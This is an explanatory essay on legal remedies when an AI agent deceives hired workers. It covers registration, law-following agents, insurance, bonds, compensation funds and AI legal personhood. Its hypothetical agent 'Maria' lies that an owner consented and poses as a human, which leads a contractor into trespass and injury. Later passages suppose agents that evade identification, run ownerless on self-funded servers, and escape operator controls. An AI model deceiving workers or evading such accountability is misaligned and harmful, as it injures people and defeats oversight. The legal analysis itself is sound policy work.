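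The main objection to registration is privacy. The buyer in *Kelly Asphalt* had a lawful reason to hide from a competitor, and someone escaping a violent partner may not want a removal worker to know their name. A sealed register could solve much of this problem by releasing the customer's identity only to someone with a plausible claim. Evasion is harder to prevent, because an agent running on an open-weight model can leave out its identifier or copy another agent's, and can contact workers by ordinary email. Registration would work best on marketplaces, where a platform can refuse to connect the parties or hold the money.

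### Agents that refuse to break the law

The reforms above either compensate people or make it easier to find a defendant. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) aim to prevent the wrong itself. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when a user orders them, especially in high-stakes settings such as government.

Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read and reason about legal texts. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents. An agent could then act illegally even though it had no rights and nobody could sue it.

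*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a start-up founder whose agents research the market, build a prototype and write forecasts for investors, all without supervision. If the forecasts are too optimistic, the agent may have done something that would be fraud if a human had done it. Kolt calls such agents "de facto" subjects of law, because their behavior either complies with the law or doesn't, whatever their legal status. AI safety laws in California and New York already describe some risks from frontier models by whether the same conduct by a human would be a crime such as theft or extortion.

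A law-following agent would probably not have told the contractor that the owner had agreed, since that would have tricked the contractor into trespassing. It could have asked the owner for permission, or told the retailer that it couldn't get the pictures lawfully. The contractor would never have gone in, which would have avoided both the $3,000 cost of the door and the $18,000 cost of the fall.

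It is less clear that the agent would have avoided a careless mistake about the floor at a site the contractor was allowed to enter, because an agent that misreads a plan doesn't know that what it says is false. The proposal also focuses on core parts of the law, such as constitutional and criminal law, and many ordinary misrepresentations aren't crimes. Posing as "Maria" might be legal in some places if everything else in the job post were true.

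The strongest objection to training agents to follow the law is that they may misjudge what is legal, because laws conflict, vary between states and often depend on what is reasonable. An agent might miss unlawful jobs or refuse lawful ones, such as photographing a warehouse from the street. Developers also can't guarantee that the training will work. In the longer term, Kolt worries that highly capable agents may help write and interpret the laws they are supposed to follow.

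### Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

*Acting with AI* acknowledges that deciding who is responsible doesn't ensure that the victim gets paid. Yao cites European scholars who have proposed compulsory insurance and guarantee funds for this reason. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 offers a model. When an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured contractor could similarly claim the $18,000 from the agent's insurer and leave the three companies to dispute liability among themselves.

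Yao suggests that insurers charge lower premiums for agents that meet the Reasonable Agent standard, and warns that insurance without such conditions could make companies careless.

Compulsory insurance would be difficult to introduce because many insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. If a legislature made cover compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, small businesses might have to stop using agents to hire people. Some cover does exist, and Yao mentions a product for small businesses that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced in March 2026.

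A bond is a simpler alternative. A software firm would have to arrange for, say, $25,000 to be available for claims, which is enough to pay everyone in the warehouse example. Requiring a bond from each user would make little sense, because if a bond cost 2% of its value per year, the retailer would pay $500 to run a $400 errand. A software firm could spread the cost over all its customers, but then one bond might have to cover many injuries.

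Requiring users to carry insurance or post a bond doesn't help a deceived contractor if the user ignored the requirement or can't be found. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Marketplaces for AI agents could pay for a similar fund through a small charge on each job.

Honest customers would object to a fund that made them pay for other people's lies. The fund might also attract false claims, since a worker could hire themselves through an anonymous agent and then report an injury. Covering only medical bills, with proof of treatment, would prevent most false claims. The contractor would then get the $18,000 but not the $335. The platform could protect that smaller amount more cheaply by requiring a deposit before work starts.

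### Legal personhood

A more radical reform would make AI agents legal persons with their own assets, so that a deceived contractor could sue the agent itself and be paid from those assets. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission didn't adopt it.

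Personhood would make attribution much simpler. The contractor wouldn't have to prove whose tool the agent was or what anyone at the retailer knew, because the defendant would be the agent that read the plan and wrote the message. Personhood would also let agents enforce their own contracts. Kolt expects agents will want to use contracts and courts to carry out their tasks, for instance to get a refund from a supplier that didn't deliver.

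Critics fear that businesses would use such agents to avoid their own responsibilities. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warn of this risk with artificial legal persons in *Of, For, and By the People*. In the warehouse example, if the retailer gave Maria $400 and the law treated her debts as hers alone, the contractor and the owner would share the $400 in proportion to their claims. The contractor would get $344 of the $18,335 owed, the owner would get $56 of the $3,000, and the retailer would keep the photographs.

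Supporters of legal personhood for AI agents can answer that companies already limit their owners' liability, and that the law could require each agent to have enough capital or insurance. This is a fair answer, but it makes personhood look unnecessary. If insurance would cover the contractor's $18,000 claim, a statute could simply require the retailer or the software firm to buy it. Courts can also sometimes make a company's owners pay when they have abused its separate status, but the contractor would have to prove that abuse in addition to the original claim.

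It is also unclear which entity would be the legal person, because a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model and an agent can change models halfway through a task. For example, a judgment against Maria may or may not bind a copy started the next morning. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026), one of several recent works on AI personhood that Kolt lists, addresses this question. Utah has already passed a law, in 2024, that forbids the state to recognize AI as a legal person.

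### Agents with no identifiable owner

Legal personhood for AI agents is most attractive when there is nobody else to sue. Suppose the person who set up Maria has died or abandoned her, and she still runs on a rented server that she pays for in cryptocurrency. No user wants the photographs any more, and no company sold the agent. Attributing Maria's actions to a person or company would then get the contractor no compensation.

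The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company statutes already allow an AI agent to acquire a legal status. A founder would set up a limited liability company, commit it by agreement to following a program's decisions, and then leave it without any human members. Other scholars dispute his reading of the statutes, and no court has had to decide whether such a company could hire someone and defend a claim. If Bayern is right, a deceived contractor could at least sue the company and try to seize its property.

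Seizing money held by Maria, the AI agent, could be difficult. A court can order a bank to hand over the money in an account, but it can't take cryptocurrency from a wallet if only the software has the key. Making Maria a legal person wouldn't change that. A court could order the server company to shut her down, which would protect future workers but wouldn't pay the injured worker's medical bills.

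It would be better to stop agents from becoming ownerless. A registration law could keep the last registered operator liable, even after abandoning the agent, until someone else took it over. Marketplaces and server companies could suspend an agent whose operator no longer answered. If an agent escaped these controls, then of the proposals here, only a compensation fund would reliably pay the contractor, because it doesn't depend on finding an owner or a wallet.
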